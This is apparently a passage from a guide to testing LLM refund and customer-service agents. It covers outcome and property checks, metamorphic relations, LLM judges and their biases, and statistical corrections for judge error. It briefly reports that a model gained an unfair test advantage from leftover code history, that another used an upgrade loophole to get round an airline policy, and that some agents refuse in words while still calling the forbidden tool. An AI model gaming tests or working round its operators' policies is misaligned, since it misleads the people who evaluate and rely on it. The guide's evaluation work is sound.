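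*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) combines stand-ins with traces, which record every model call and tool use in a conversation. A test can then check, for example, that the assistant looked up the order before it called the payment service. If the check fails, the trace helps the developer find the step that went wrong.

None of this tests the model's own decisions. In *Behavioral testing for AI agents* (2026), the software company Red Hat describes a hypothetical update that passes every such test but then runs a web search whenever a user types "Hello". The shop's stubbed tests can show that the code would block a £43.00 payment, but not how often the model would attempt one.

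### Checking the outcome

With the real model back in place, the most useful check is of the shop's records after the run. This check ignores the wording of the reply, so it treats every acceptable wording alike. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) defines it as a function that takes the records' state before and after the run and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. For a flight booking, the function checks for a confirmed reservation in the right passenger's name.

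Comparing the two states also reveals unwanted changes. For the leaking kettle, the code should find one new refund of £34.00, for the right order and to the original card, and no other change anywhere in the database. The last condition catches an assistant that issues the refund twice or also cancels the customer's toaster order.

Each run needs a fresh copy of the records. Otherwise the refund from the first run will still be in them during the second, and an assistant that does nothing could pass. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the history of code changes left by earlier runs.

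Anthropic found that also checking the exact sequence of steps is too rigid, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers didn't anticipate. But some steps are necessary even when the outcome is right. The sample refund test in Anthropic's guide rightly requires the agent to verify the customer's identity, since issuing a refund without doing so is a serious lapse even if the refund is correct. A reasonable rule is to check a step only if the shop would object to the agent skipping it even when the outcome was right.

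Outcome checks miss faults that exist only in the reply. If the assistant pays £34.00 but tells the customer to expect £43.00, the records are correct but the customer has been misinformed. Red Hat also warns of agents that refuse a forbidden request in words but call the tool anyway, which a check on the text alone would miss.

### Property checks

Property-based testing goes back to QuickCheck, a tool that Koen Claessen and John Hughes published in 2000 for the programming language Haskell. The developer states a property that must hold for every valid input, and the tool generates many random inputs to find one that breaks it. For example, a function that sorts a list must return the same items it received, with no item larger than the next. Those two properties are enough to check the result for any list, so the developer doesn't have to write out the expected output.

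The refund assistant has no set of properties that settles everything, but it has several that every good run must satisfy:

| Property | What the code checks | A fault it catches | A fault it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | The payment request has an order number, an amount and a card | A missing order number | The number of another customer's order |
| Length | A reply sent by text message fits in 320 characters | A reply that the phone network cuts off | A short reply that answers nothing |
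| Required facts | A refusal contains the delivery date, the 30-day limit and the word REVIEW | "Unfortunately we can't help with this." | The right date, described as the date of purchase |
| Forbidden action | No payment goes to a card the customer didn't pay with | A refund to a card number typed into the chat | A promise to pay a different card later |
| Limit | Total refunds on an item never exceed its price | £43.00 for a £34.00 kettle | £34.00 paid on day 45 |

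If every acceptable output has a certain property, a check for that property accepts all of them, but it can also accept bad outputs that have it. In Barr and colleagues' terms, such a check is a complete oracle but seldom a sound one. Checking for more properties excludes more bad outputs, without rejecting good ones as long as every good output has each new property.

The shop can randomise its inputs as QuickCheck does. A short program generates orders with one to five items, random prices and delivery dates within the past 60 days, then adds a refund request to each. Because the program has each order's details, it can calculate whether a refund is due and for how much. This lets the shop expand its six test cases into hundreds, including combinations the team might not have thought of, such as a customer returning one of two identical kettles bought at different prices.

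Property checks also work on images. Suppose the shop uses an image generator to make product pictures on a white background. Many pictures of a kettle would be acceptable, but code can check that each file is 1,200 pixels square and that at least 99% of the pixels along its outer edge are nearly white. The edge check catches a kettle on a kitchen worktop or one cropped at the spout. Both checks accept a kettle with two spouts or a blank white square, so the team needs a further check that the picture contains a kettle.

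Language models can draft properties, but somebody has to review them. The survey *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) reports that earlier researchers found model-written properties for ordinary code were often false or trivial, such as a check that a function returns the right type of value. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) describes a more capable tool, in which a coding agent writes the tests, runs them and discards what it judges to be false alarms. The tool's developers reviewed 50 of the remaining alarms, chosen from among those a model had ranked highest, and found that 28 were real bugs.

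### Metamorphic relations

Metamorphic relations, which are rules for how a known change in the input should affect the output, also come from software engineering. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) traces them to a 1998 proposal by T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu, and illustrates the idea with a function that squares numbers. A tester may not know the square of 7,318, but does know that −7,318 has the same square. If the function returns different results for the two numbers, it has a fault.

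Formally, a relation is an implication:

Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

Here f is the system, Rᵢ is the relation between the inputs, and Rₒ is the relation that must then hold between the outputs. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into four steps: the tester takes an original input, transforms it, runs the system on both versions, and checks whether Rₒ holds between the outputs. The tester can apply one relation to any number of inputs, and nobody has to label the right answers.

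Three relations suit the refund assistant. Each starts from the £34 kettle that arrived 12 days ago.

| Change to the request | What must hold | What a violation shows | What the relation misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing: "My kettle leaks, can I have a refund?" becomes "This thing drips everywhere. Money back please." | Both runs produce the same payment | At least one of the decisions is wrong, but not which one | A wrongful refusal of both requests |
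| Name: Emily Clark becomes Mohammed Khan on an identical order | Both runs produce the same payment | The assistant decided two identical cases differently | Equal refunds, with a ruder reply to one customer |
| Amount: the customer demands £60 instead of £34 | The payment does not rise | The assistant pays more than the kettle cost | A payment of £43.00 both times |

Only the third relation shows which run is faulty, because the tester knows the price and therefore the most the shop should pay. None of the three can show that a decision is right, since an assistant that told every customer "Please contact our returns team" would satisfy all of them.

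Non-determinism makes the test results harder to interpret. If Emily gets a refund and Mohammed doesn't, the shop has found a fault, but it must run the test repeatedly with each name to find out whether the name caused it.

#### How often the alarms are real

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) report the largest study of this method on language models in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*. They collected 191 relations from 44 papers and applied 36 of them to GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, all old models now. The models answered questions about a passage, judged whether one sentence follows from another, rated how positive a text is, and named the relationship between two things in a text. In about 561,000 tests, the models violated the relations 18% of the time on average.

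The violation rate depended heavily on the relation. Paraphrasing the input produced violations in 17% of tests, and adding an irrelevant sentence at the end produced them in 11%. The highest rate was 80%, for a relation that swaps two things in a question, so that "parent of" should become "child of". That figure is probably inflated, because such questions often have several right answers and the software that compared the outputs could wrongly count a valid one as a violation.

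One of the 36 relations is that the same input, run twice, should get equivalent answers. The models violated it in 10% of tests. Those violations must have started with ordinary variation between runs, because the inputs were identical. The paraphrasing tests used a somewhat different mix of inputs, so this 10% can't simply be subtracted from their 17%, but much of the apparent sensitivity to wording may have been chance. Any team that uses metamorphic relations should include this control, which takes one extra run per case.

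The researchers also read more than 900 violations by hand and judged 62% of them to be real faults, so about 38% were false alarms. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the software used in the study, gives a false alarm rate of 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. The most common cause was the transformation. In one case, the software introduced a spelling mistake that turned "capital" into "apitpul", making a question about Chile's capital hard for anyone to answer. In other cases, both answers were acceptable but the comparison still reported a violation, as with "son" and "successor" for the relationship between Charles I and Charles II.

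Missed faults were even more common. The data came with human labels, so the researchers could see when a model's original answer was wrong. It was wrong in about 37% of tests, and in nearly three quarters of those the relation held anyway, usually because the model made a similar mistake on both versions. But about 11% of all tests violated a relation even though the original answer was right. Tests that used only the labelled inputs would have missed any real faults among these.

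Checking an agent's final result instead of its wording avoids false alarms when it phrases a correct answer differently. In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta reworded tasks for agents and checked whether they still reached the right final state, whatever they wrote along the way. Agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 96.9% of runs with the original wording, and in 88.1% with synonyms, reordered instructions, irrelevant details and mid-task corrections. Failures rose from 5 to 19 per 160 runs, but the test used only 20 tasks, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. The method doesn't work when the rewording changes what the user is asking for.

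If one customer asks the refund assistant whether they can still return a kettle, and another in the same situation asks whether it is too late, one reply should start with "yes" and the other with "no". A check that expected the same first word from both would wrongly flag a correct pair of replies.

*AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) automates the kind of change that moves a request across a policy limit. The tool talks to a customer-service agent, extracts the conditions the agent states, and writes tests for them. It then transforms those tests, for example by leaving out one of the two personal details that a bank requires before it changes an account. The tests found all eight policy faults that the researchers planted in an airline agent, but only four of the eight planted in a retail agent.

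Terragni suggests starting with five to ten relations and watching how the violation rate changes between versions. Comparing versions this way seems the best use of the relations before a release. If the current assistant violates the rephrasing relation in 6% of pairs and the candidate in 15%, somebody should read the new violations, even though some will be false alarms.

### Similarity to a reference answer

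A team that has a good reply stored for each test case may want to score new replies by how closely they resemble it. The simplest methods count shared words. They give a higher score to the assistant's incorrect £43.00 reply, which has 19 of the stored reply's 20 words, than to the cheerful, correct £34.00 reply, which has only five.

Newer methods compare meanings. A model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

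similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result lies between −1 and 1, with higher values for texts the model represents as more alike. This helps the cheerful reply pass, but it does little to catch the wrong amount. Two replies about refunding a kettle are close in subject and tone even if one gives the wrong price or contains a stray "not".

Kohl and colleagues point out that someone also has to choose the score at which a reply passes. Cho and colleagues tuned theirs by hand and chose 0.8 for "equivalent". Even so, 31% of the false alarms in their question-answering task arose because the score failed to match "unknown" with another way of saying the same thing.

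Similarity scores are still useful for sorting replies. A tester with 500 replies and time to read 50 could start with those least like the reference. But testers shouldn't use a score to decide whether a refund reply passes when code can check the amount directly.

### Checks that are too narrow

A check is too narrow if it fails good work. A recent example comes from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations made by the company Sierra. In one conversation, an airline customer with a basic economy ticket wanted to fly two days later than booked. The airline's policy forbade changes to basic economy flights, so the test counted only a refusal as correct. But the policy also let any passenger change cabin, and passengers in higher cabins could change flights. Claude Opus 4.5 therefore proposed an upgrade followed by a change of flight, which the test scored as a failure.

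Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* presents the solution as insightful and legitimate. The solution was better for the customer than a refusal, though it cost more than the original ticket. Anthropic was more guarded in the model's system card, a longer document on its testing. The card describes the upgrade as a way to reach an outcome the policy was meant to prevent, and adds that the model sometimes cancelled a booking and made a new one with the same result.

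Both descriptions are fair. The model obeyed the policy as written, so a test of compliance with that policy should have passed it. If the airline wants to block every route to a change, it has to say so clearly in its policy. When Anthropic's researchers added such wording, the model stopped using the loopholes.

The narrow check also distorted a comparison between models. On the original airline tests, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% and the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70%. After Anthropic corrected the loophole problem and several other errors in the tests, Opus scored 87.8% and Sonnet 77.4%. A team choosing between the models on the original scores would have thought them equal.

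The shop's own policy has a similar gap. On day 29, the assistant could offer a hesitant customer an exchange, and the new kettle's delivery date would give the customer 30 more days to ask for a refund. The criteria don't settle whether this is good service or a way around the limit, so the manager should decide before anyone writes a check for it.

Narrow checks often come from expectations that nobody wrote down. Lin and colleagues examined tests from an earlier automatic tool and found that 22% to 36% of them, depending on the set, expected behaviour that the agent's instructions, code and documents didn't support. Sometimes a check contradicts the instructions. According to Anthropic's guide, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found tasks that asked agents to reach a stated score but passed only those that exceeded it. Models that followed the instructions therefore did worse than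 those that ignored them.

### Checks that are too loose

A check is too loose if a system can pass it without doing the task. Three of the shop's six test cases call for no refund, so an assistant that never responds would pass the outcome check on those three. An assistant that pasted the full returns policy into every message would pass most checks for required facts. Red Hat's sample tests have the same weakness. The test for "Hello" requires the agent to call no tools and lists no words the reply must contain, so a blank reply would pass both checks.

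These gaps matter more once developers start using the tests to improve the system, because any change that raises the score will look like progress. Testers can close them by pairing each check for something the assistant must not do with a check for something it must do. For the furious customer on day 31, the code should confirm that no money moved and that the reply gives the date, the limit and how to request a review.

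The team can test its checks by running them on deliberately useless assistants, such as one that says nothing, one that refunds every order in full, and one that sends everybody the returns policy. If any of them passes all six cases, the checks need more work.

Replies that a person has already graded give a better measure. The returns team accepted 42 of the 60 early replies and found fault with the other 18. Suppose the coded checks fail 3 of the 42 good replies, a false failure rate of 7%, and pass 6 of the 18 bad ones, a false pass rate of 33%. A developer reads those six and finds that four offered "store credit", which the code missed because it searched only for "voucher". Adding "store credit" to the check cuts the false passes to two, or 11%, but the developer should confirm the improvement on fresh replies, since the new check was made to fit these.

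The two bad replies that still pass are refusals. Each contains the delivery date, the 30-day limit and the word REVIEW, but the sentences are so muddled that a customer wouldn't know what to do next. Checking for more keywords won't catch these replies, because the problem is their unclear wording.

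## Grading open-ended answers with models and people

Code couldn't catch the refund assistant's two muddled refusals, and it can't reliably check any other criterion that depends on the meaning of a whole text, such as whether a summary leaves out the main point. A person or a model has to read the output to grade it on these criteria.

Open-ended answers can be graded by a person or by an LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's output. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) gave the practice its name. An LLM judge can grade thousands of replies overnight for little money, which suits a team that reruns its tests after every change. But LLM judges make mistakes, many of them in a consistent direction, so people still have to label a sample of replies to measure how often the judge is wrong.

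### Building a judge for refusals

The shop should give the judge only the questions that code can't settle. For refusals, the open question is whether a customer would understand the reply, so the team writes this prompt:

> An online shop's assistant has refused a refund. You will see the shop's refund policy, the delivery record and the full conversation. Answer one question: after reading the assistant's last reply, would an ordinary customer know how to ask a member of staff for a review? Answer PASS, FAIL or CANNOT TELL, and copy out the sentence that decided it. Ignore the reply's length and tone.

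The copied sentence lets a person check a verdict in seconds. Mughal and Bilal point out that the label "LLM-as-a-judge" describes how a verdict is produced but not why anyone should trust it. The policy is included to give people a reason to trust it, since the judge can then base its verdict on the shop's own rules instead of whatever it learned in training about shops in general, many of which have different deadlines.

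Anthropic recommends a separate judge for each dimension of quality, using a clear rubric. If one judge graded clarity, tone and completeness together, the team couldn't tell which had caused a failure or measure how accurately the judge grades each one. The evidence on bias is mixed. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) reports that structured grading on several dimensions cut judges' bias towards their own outputs by 31.5% on average. But *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found slightly more of this bias when a judge was given one criterion at a time than when it was given the whole list.

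Pass or fail is usually a better scale than marks out of ten. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) describes an earlier project in which GPT-4 graded answers on a 10-point scale. Compared with human scores, its marks fell into only three groups, 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10, so most of the apparent precision was noise. A team that wants a finer scale can add up several pass/fail criteria. This also gives partial credit to an assistant that verifies the customer and identifies the problem but then fails to issue the refund.

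The CANNOT TELL option follows Anthropic's advice to let the judge withhold a verdict when it lacks information, so that it doesn't invent a reason for one. A member of staff should grade the replies marked CANNOT TELL. Leaving them out would probably raise the pass rate, because replies that are hard to grade are more likely to be bad.

### Absolute scores and pairwise preferences

A judge can also compare two replies to the same request and pick the better one. This often reveals differences that are missed when each reply is scored separately. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score answers to 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave two answers to the same prompt identical scores 67% of the time.

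Landesberg then gave the same judge 7,000 pairs of answers to compare directly. Ties fell from 60% to 4%, and agreement with the reference labels rose from 61% to 81%, counting a tie as half right. The judge could often tell apart answers it had scored equally. When the reference labels favoured one answer in such a pair, the judge picked that answer about 78% of the time in the direct comparison.

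The study also shows how an overall correlation can mislead. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels across all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement was about which prompts tended to get poor answers from every model, and knowing that doesn't help anyone choose between two versions of a product.

Comparisons also pick up differences that don't matter. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), adding a distracting feature to an answer reversed far more pairwise verdicts than absolute scores, and judges tended to avoid ties even when the researchers had matched the answers in quality. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) found the same tendency in two OpenAI models. Their scores for pairs of good answers differed by an average of only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, but they kept picking winners in direct comparisons.

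Pairwise comparison gives evidence of which version is better, but not of whether either is good enough. Suppose the judge prefers the candidate's refusals to the old version's in 70% of pairs. The candidate is probably better, but customers might still not understand half of its refusals. If the shop requires 95% of refusals to be clear, it needs pass/fail grades. Pairwise comparison is more useful for choosing between two versions that both meet the requirement, or for judging qualities such as warmth that have no natural pass mark. Comparing many versions also takes a lot of grading, since ten versions make 45 pairs.

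### How large the judges' errors are

The order of the answers can change a pairwise verdict. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) showed 21 judges each pair of answers in both orders. An unbiased judge would pick each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of that, and Claude Opus 4.6 within 0.4. GPT-5.4 was 8 points away, and the small model Qwen 3 8B was 19 points away, so it chose one position about 69% of the time. Three judges in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) picked the first answer in 61% to 66% of comparisons.

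Evaluators can control for answer order by running every comparison in both orders and counting a win only if the same answer wins both times. This doubles the number of judgments but shows how often the order decided the result. In Norman and colleagues' study, swapping the answers changed a typical judge's verdict on 9% of the pairs in MT-Bench, a set of human preferences, and on 17% in JudgeBench, whose items have objectively correct answers.

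Studies disagree about whether judges favour longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no relationship between the difference in the answers' lengths and the verdict, with correlations below 0.011 for all 21 judges. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, however, judges chose the longer answer in 55% to 81% of pairs whose scores were nearly tied. These findings may be compatible, because a slight preference for length would matter most when little else separated the answers. Norman and colleagues also used only one prompt template and warn against generalising from it. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its five judges favoured longer answers while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones, so a team can't assume it knows which way a judge will err.

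Judges also tend to be lenient towards their own work. Pombal and colleagues tested this on programming tasks, where running the code shows whether it passes each test. They counted how often a judge wrongly passed code that had failed a test. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to make this mistake with its own code as with code from unrelated models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8 times as likely. GPT-5's verdicts were 97% accurate overall, so its ratio compares small numbers of errors. The ratio shrank when the researchers grouped the tasks by difficulty, but it was still at least seven in three of the four groups.

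On HealthBench, which grades medical conversations against criteria written by people, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4 points out of 100 higher than a committee of five other judges did, after adjusting for its general tendency to score highly. Two Llama judges showed no such bias. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among judges from different companies reduced the bias but didn't remove it. The simplest precaution for the shop is to use a judge from a different model family than the assistant's. If it is comparing assistants from two families, the judge should come from a third family.

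A judge can also give different verdicts when it repeats the same comparison. Yagubyan ran each comparison 50 times and found that an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority for that pair. About 30% of the questions produced the same verdict every time, while on 28% more than a fifth of the verdicts differed from the majority. A majority vote needed an average of 11 repeats to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of all 50. The study used only 29 tasks, two small OpenAI models and answers deliberately close in quality, so 11 shouldn't be taken as a general rule.

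Repeating a comparison averages out random error but not bias. A judge that always chose the first answer, for example, would be perfectly consistent. In Norman and colleagues' study, Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability (0.992) of the judges tested for it, but also the worst position bias.

### Measuring and correcting the judge's errors

A team can measure a judge's errors on its own task by having people label a random sample of the replies the judge has graded. Suppose the candidate produces 2,200 refusals from the shop's randomly generated orders. The judge grades all of them, and people label 200 chosen at random without seeing the judge's verdicts:

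| | People pass it | People fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes it | 133 | 18 |
| Judge fails it | 7 | 42 |

Sensitivity is the share of good replies that the judge passes, here 133 of 140, or 0.95. Specificity is the share of bad replies that it fails, here 42 of 60, or 0.70. This judge rarely fails a clear refusal, but it passes 30% of the muddled ones.

These two numbers determine how the judge distorts the pass rate. If the true pass rate is p, the rate q that the judge reports will on average be

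q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

When 70% of refusals are clear, the judge passes 0.70 × 0.95 = 66.5% of all refusals correctly and another 0.30 × 0.30 = 9% by mistake, so it reports 75.5%. Rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here p = (0.755 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.455 / 0.65 = 0.70. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges.

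The judge's errors also make improvements look smaller. If the next version raises the true rate from 70% to 80%, the measured rate will be 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 82%, a gain of 6.5 points instead of 10. The errors multiply every true difference by sensitivity + specificity − 1, here 0.65. This factor, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality. When it is 0, the correction would divide by zero, and the true rate can't be recovered from the grades.

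The same judge can overrate one version and underrate another. With these error rates, it overstates true pass rates below about 86% and understates those above. A nearly finished product can therefore look worse than it is, because the judge wrongly rejects more replies than it wrongly accepts.

### Combining a few human labels with many machine grades

A different sample of 200 human labels would give somewhat different values for sensitivity and specificity. Specificity depends on only 60 bad replies here, so a few unusual ones could move it by several points. The correction then magnifies the error because it divides by 0.65. Grading another million replies by machine would not reduce this error, because it would add no information about how often the judge is wrong.

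Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that allows for both samples. For the shop, it is 70% plus or minus 7.2 points. Using only the 200 human labels, of which 70% were passes, would have given a margin of 6.4 points, so adding the machine grades made the estimate less precise.

Under Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad replies must be right about 85% of the time before the corrected result can be more precise than the human labels alone. This holds even with unlimited machine grades. None of the seven judges they tested on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier set.

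Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, makes better use of the same data. It takes the judge's pass rate on the replies nobody labelled and adds the average difference between the human and machine grades on the labelled ones:

estimate = judge's rate on unlabelled replies + (human rate − judge's rate on labelled replies)

If the judge passes 75.5% of both groups and people pass 70%, the estimate is 75.5 + (70 − 75.5) = 70%. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

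estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on unlabelled replies − judge's rate on labelled replies)

If the judge had passed only 72.5% of the 2,000 unlabelled replies, that would suggest the labelled sample happened to contain more good replies than usual, so the estimate should be lower than 70%. The weight λ determines how much lower, and its best value depends on how closely the judge's grades follow the human ones. Here that value is about 0.67, which gives an estimate of 68%. With a useless judge, λ would be close to 0 and the estimate would stay close to 70%.

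Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance of each method. Their formulas give these results for the shop:

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw pass rate on 2,000 replies | 75.5% | ±1.9 points |
| 200 human labels alone | 70% | ±6.4 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 70% | ±7.2 points |
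| PPI | 70% | ±5.2 points |
| PPI++ | 70% | ±4.8 points |

The raw rate has by far the smallest margin, but it is the only wrong answer in the table. PPI++ gives an estimate as precise as about 355 human labels would, so the shop avoided labelling roughly 155 more replies by using the machine grades.

A weaker judge may not reduce the number of human labels needed. Chen and colleagues estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to three other models, using GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 as the judge and human labels for 10% of the comparisons. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 76 to 96 points for the older correction. But the ordinary formula would have given intervals of roughly 23 to 26 points from the 40 to 50 human labels alone, so these judges seem to have added nothing useful.

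### A new version needs new labels

The shop will be tempted to reuse its measurements of the judge for every later version. Lee and colleagues give an argument for doing so, which is that their correction still works if the new version produces a different share of good replies, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. PPI doesn't have this advantage, because the average gap between human and machine grades changes with the share of good replies.

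The condition is hard to meet, though. Suppose a new version still writes clear refusals 70% of the time, but its muddled ones are now more fluent, so the judge's specificity falls from 0.70 to 0.50. The judge will mark 81.5% of refusals as clear, an apparent gain of 6 points. Correcting this with the old error rates gives 79%, which increases the false gain to 9 points.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a worse case in real data. On a set of biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, with a Youden's J of 0.09 against 0.38 for Qwen's. Its raw grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used one set of error rates for both models put it 33 points behind. Both confidence intervals excluded zero. PPI++ with separate labels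 for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true gap.

The safest course is to label a fresh random sample of answers from each version the team plans to compare, using the same graders and criteria. If that costs too much for every small change, the team can label only the versions it may release and treat the grades in between as rough guidance.

Fiedler asks reports of judge-based results to state whether the score is raw or corrected, how many human labels support it, whether those labels were for outputs from the model under test, and what the judge's sensitivity and specificity were for each model. Readers should look for the same information. If those figures are poor, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim and warns against trying other formulas until one gives a pleasing answer.

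### Human graders make mistakes too

The judge agreed with people on 175 of the shop's 200 replies (87.5%), but a judge that passed every reply would have agreed on 140 (70%). Cohen's kappa, which the shop also used to compare its two experts, measures agreement beyond chance. It is 0.69 for the real judge and 0 for the one that passes everything. Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic, also measures agreement beyond chance and can be used with more than two graders or with ranked grades such as poor, fair and good.

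Agreement and kappa can differ widely. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o matched the correct label 67% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.31. Claude Opus 4.6 had 96% agreement and a kappa of 0.88. Norman and colleagues report even bigger gaps between the two measures on MT-Bench, but those percentages leave out ties, so chance agreement explains only part of the difference.

Human graders often agree no better with one another. Yagubyan cites a 2019 survey that found kappas of 0.3 to 0.6 between people grading generated text on subjective tasks. If two members of the returns team reach a kappa of only 0.5 on whether a refusal is clear, a judge that reaches 0.5 with either of them may be doing about as well as the criterion allows. The team should therefore measure agreement between people before attributing low agreement to the judge.

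Expert graders are better for some judgments than for others. Anthropic notes that fields such as law, finance and healthcare require them, and only someone who knows the shop's policy can say whether a refusal was justified. But that knowledge makes it harder to judge clarity, because a member of the returns team can fill in whatever a muddled reply leaves out. Someone who has never seen the policy will notice the gap, so the shop should have staff grade the decisions and ask ordinary customers whether the explanations are clear.

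Anthropic also lists fatigue among the weaknesses of reading transcripts by hand. A tired grader may start to skim or pass anything that looks familiar. The team can test for this by adding 20 of the morning's replies to the afternoon's pile and comparing the two sets of grades. It should also mix the old and new versions' replies in random order and hide which version wrote each one, so that neither version is graded only when the grader is tired.

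Persuasive mistakes are harder to guard against. Suppose a kettle arrived on 3 March, the customer asked for a refund on 2 April, and the assistant replied: "Your 30 days ended on 1 April, so I'm afraid we can't refund this. If you think that's wrong, reply REVIEW and one of our team will look into it." The reply is polite and easy to follow, but 2 April is day 30, so the customer is due a refund. A grader who reads the reply first may never count the days. The error is much easier to spot if graders are asked to work out the right decision from the delivery record before they read the reply.

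The shop's coded check would also catch that date, but many products have no such check. People asking for medical or personal advice often can't tell whether an answer is right, and may grade it on how confident or agreeable it sounds. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, for example, people rated flattering advice highly. If the LLM judge also overrates such answers, it will agree with the human graders, and its measured sensitivity and specificity will both be misleadingly high.

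### When human labels are not the truth

The correction formula and PPI both treat the human label as the right answer, so they estimate how many replies people would pass. The shop can use that estimate for clarity, which depends on what people understand, but it doesn't measure whether a fact such as a delivery date is correct.

Occasional mistakes by human graders can make a good judge look bad. Suppose 900 of 1,000 replies are good and 100 are bad, and a careful person mislabels 5% of each group. That person will fail 45 good replies and 95 bad ones, 140 in all. A perfect judge would fail only 95 of those 140, so its specificity would appear to be 68%. The problem gets worse as bad replies become rarer, and they should be rare by the time a product is nearly ready for release.

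Two people should label each reply in the sample independently, and a third should settle their disagreements. When the team rechecks replies on which the judge and the human label differ, it should also recheck a random selection of those on which they agree. If it rechecked only the replies on which they differ, labels could change only to match the judge's, because mistakes that both made would not be found.

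Different graders can also give different results even when nobody makes a mistake. *EuroExec* (2026), which had experts assess models' answers to executive decision tasks, acknowledges that another group of evaluators would have produced different numbers. It adds that new models become harder to compare with old ones as the original experts stop being available. A team can reduce this problem by keeping a fixed set of graded answers and asking every new grader to grade them before any new ones.

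Sometimes no single label is correct. If six out of ten customers understand a refusal, recording it as "clear" passes a message that confused the other four. The shop could instead record the share of customers who understood and decide how high that share must be. It might accept six out of ten for a joke in a greeting, but probably not for the instructions on how to challenge a refusal.

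## How many test cases and how many repeated runs

Even if the graders never made a mistake, a pass rate would still be an estimate. Suppose the shop picks 200 customer requests at random from its old emails and runs an early version of the assistant once on each. The assistant passes 140, or 70%. A different 200 emails would give a somewhat different pass rate, and so would running the same 200 again. The shop can reduce this uncertainty by adding cases or by repeating the ones it has. For the same number of runs, adding cases usually helps much more.

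### Variation between cases and between runs

Each case i has its own probability pᵢ that a run will pass. A simple request about one kettle might pass 99% of the time, and a muddled email about two orders only 40%. A single pass/fail run has a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is largest when pᵢ is 0.5 and zero when the case always passes or always fails. Averaging R independent runs divides that variance by R. Run-to-run variation then adds μ_w/R, on average, to the variance of each case's score, where μ_w is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over all cases.

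The cases also differ from one another. The variance of pᵢ between cases, σ_b², stays the same however often the shop repeats them. The two variances add up, and averaging over N independently chosen cases divides the total by N:

variance of the pass rate = (σ_b² + μ_w/R) / N

The standard error is the square root of the measured pass rate's variance, and it is roughly how far the measured rate typically falls from the true one. An interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured rate will contain the true rate about 95% of the time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies this standard statistical method to testing language models.

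The shop can estimate both variances by running every case twice. The average within-case variance, μ_w, is half the share of cases on which the two runs disagree, so 24 disagreements in 200 cases give 0.06. For single pass/fail runs, the two variances must add up to the pass rate times the failure rate, 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which leaves 0.15 for the between-case variance, σ_b².

| Cases | Runs per case | Total runs | Standard error | 95% margin |
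|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.2 points | ±6.4 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 2.8 points | ±5.6 |
| 200 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.7 points | ±5.4 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.4 points | ±2.8 |

Running the 200 emails five times each barely improves the estimate, while using the same 1,000 runs on 1,000 different emails more than halves the error. Most of the shop's cases nearly always pass or nearly always fail, so a second run usually gives the same result as the first.

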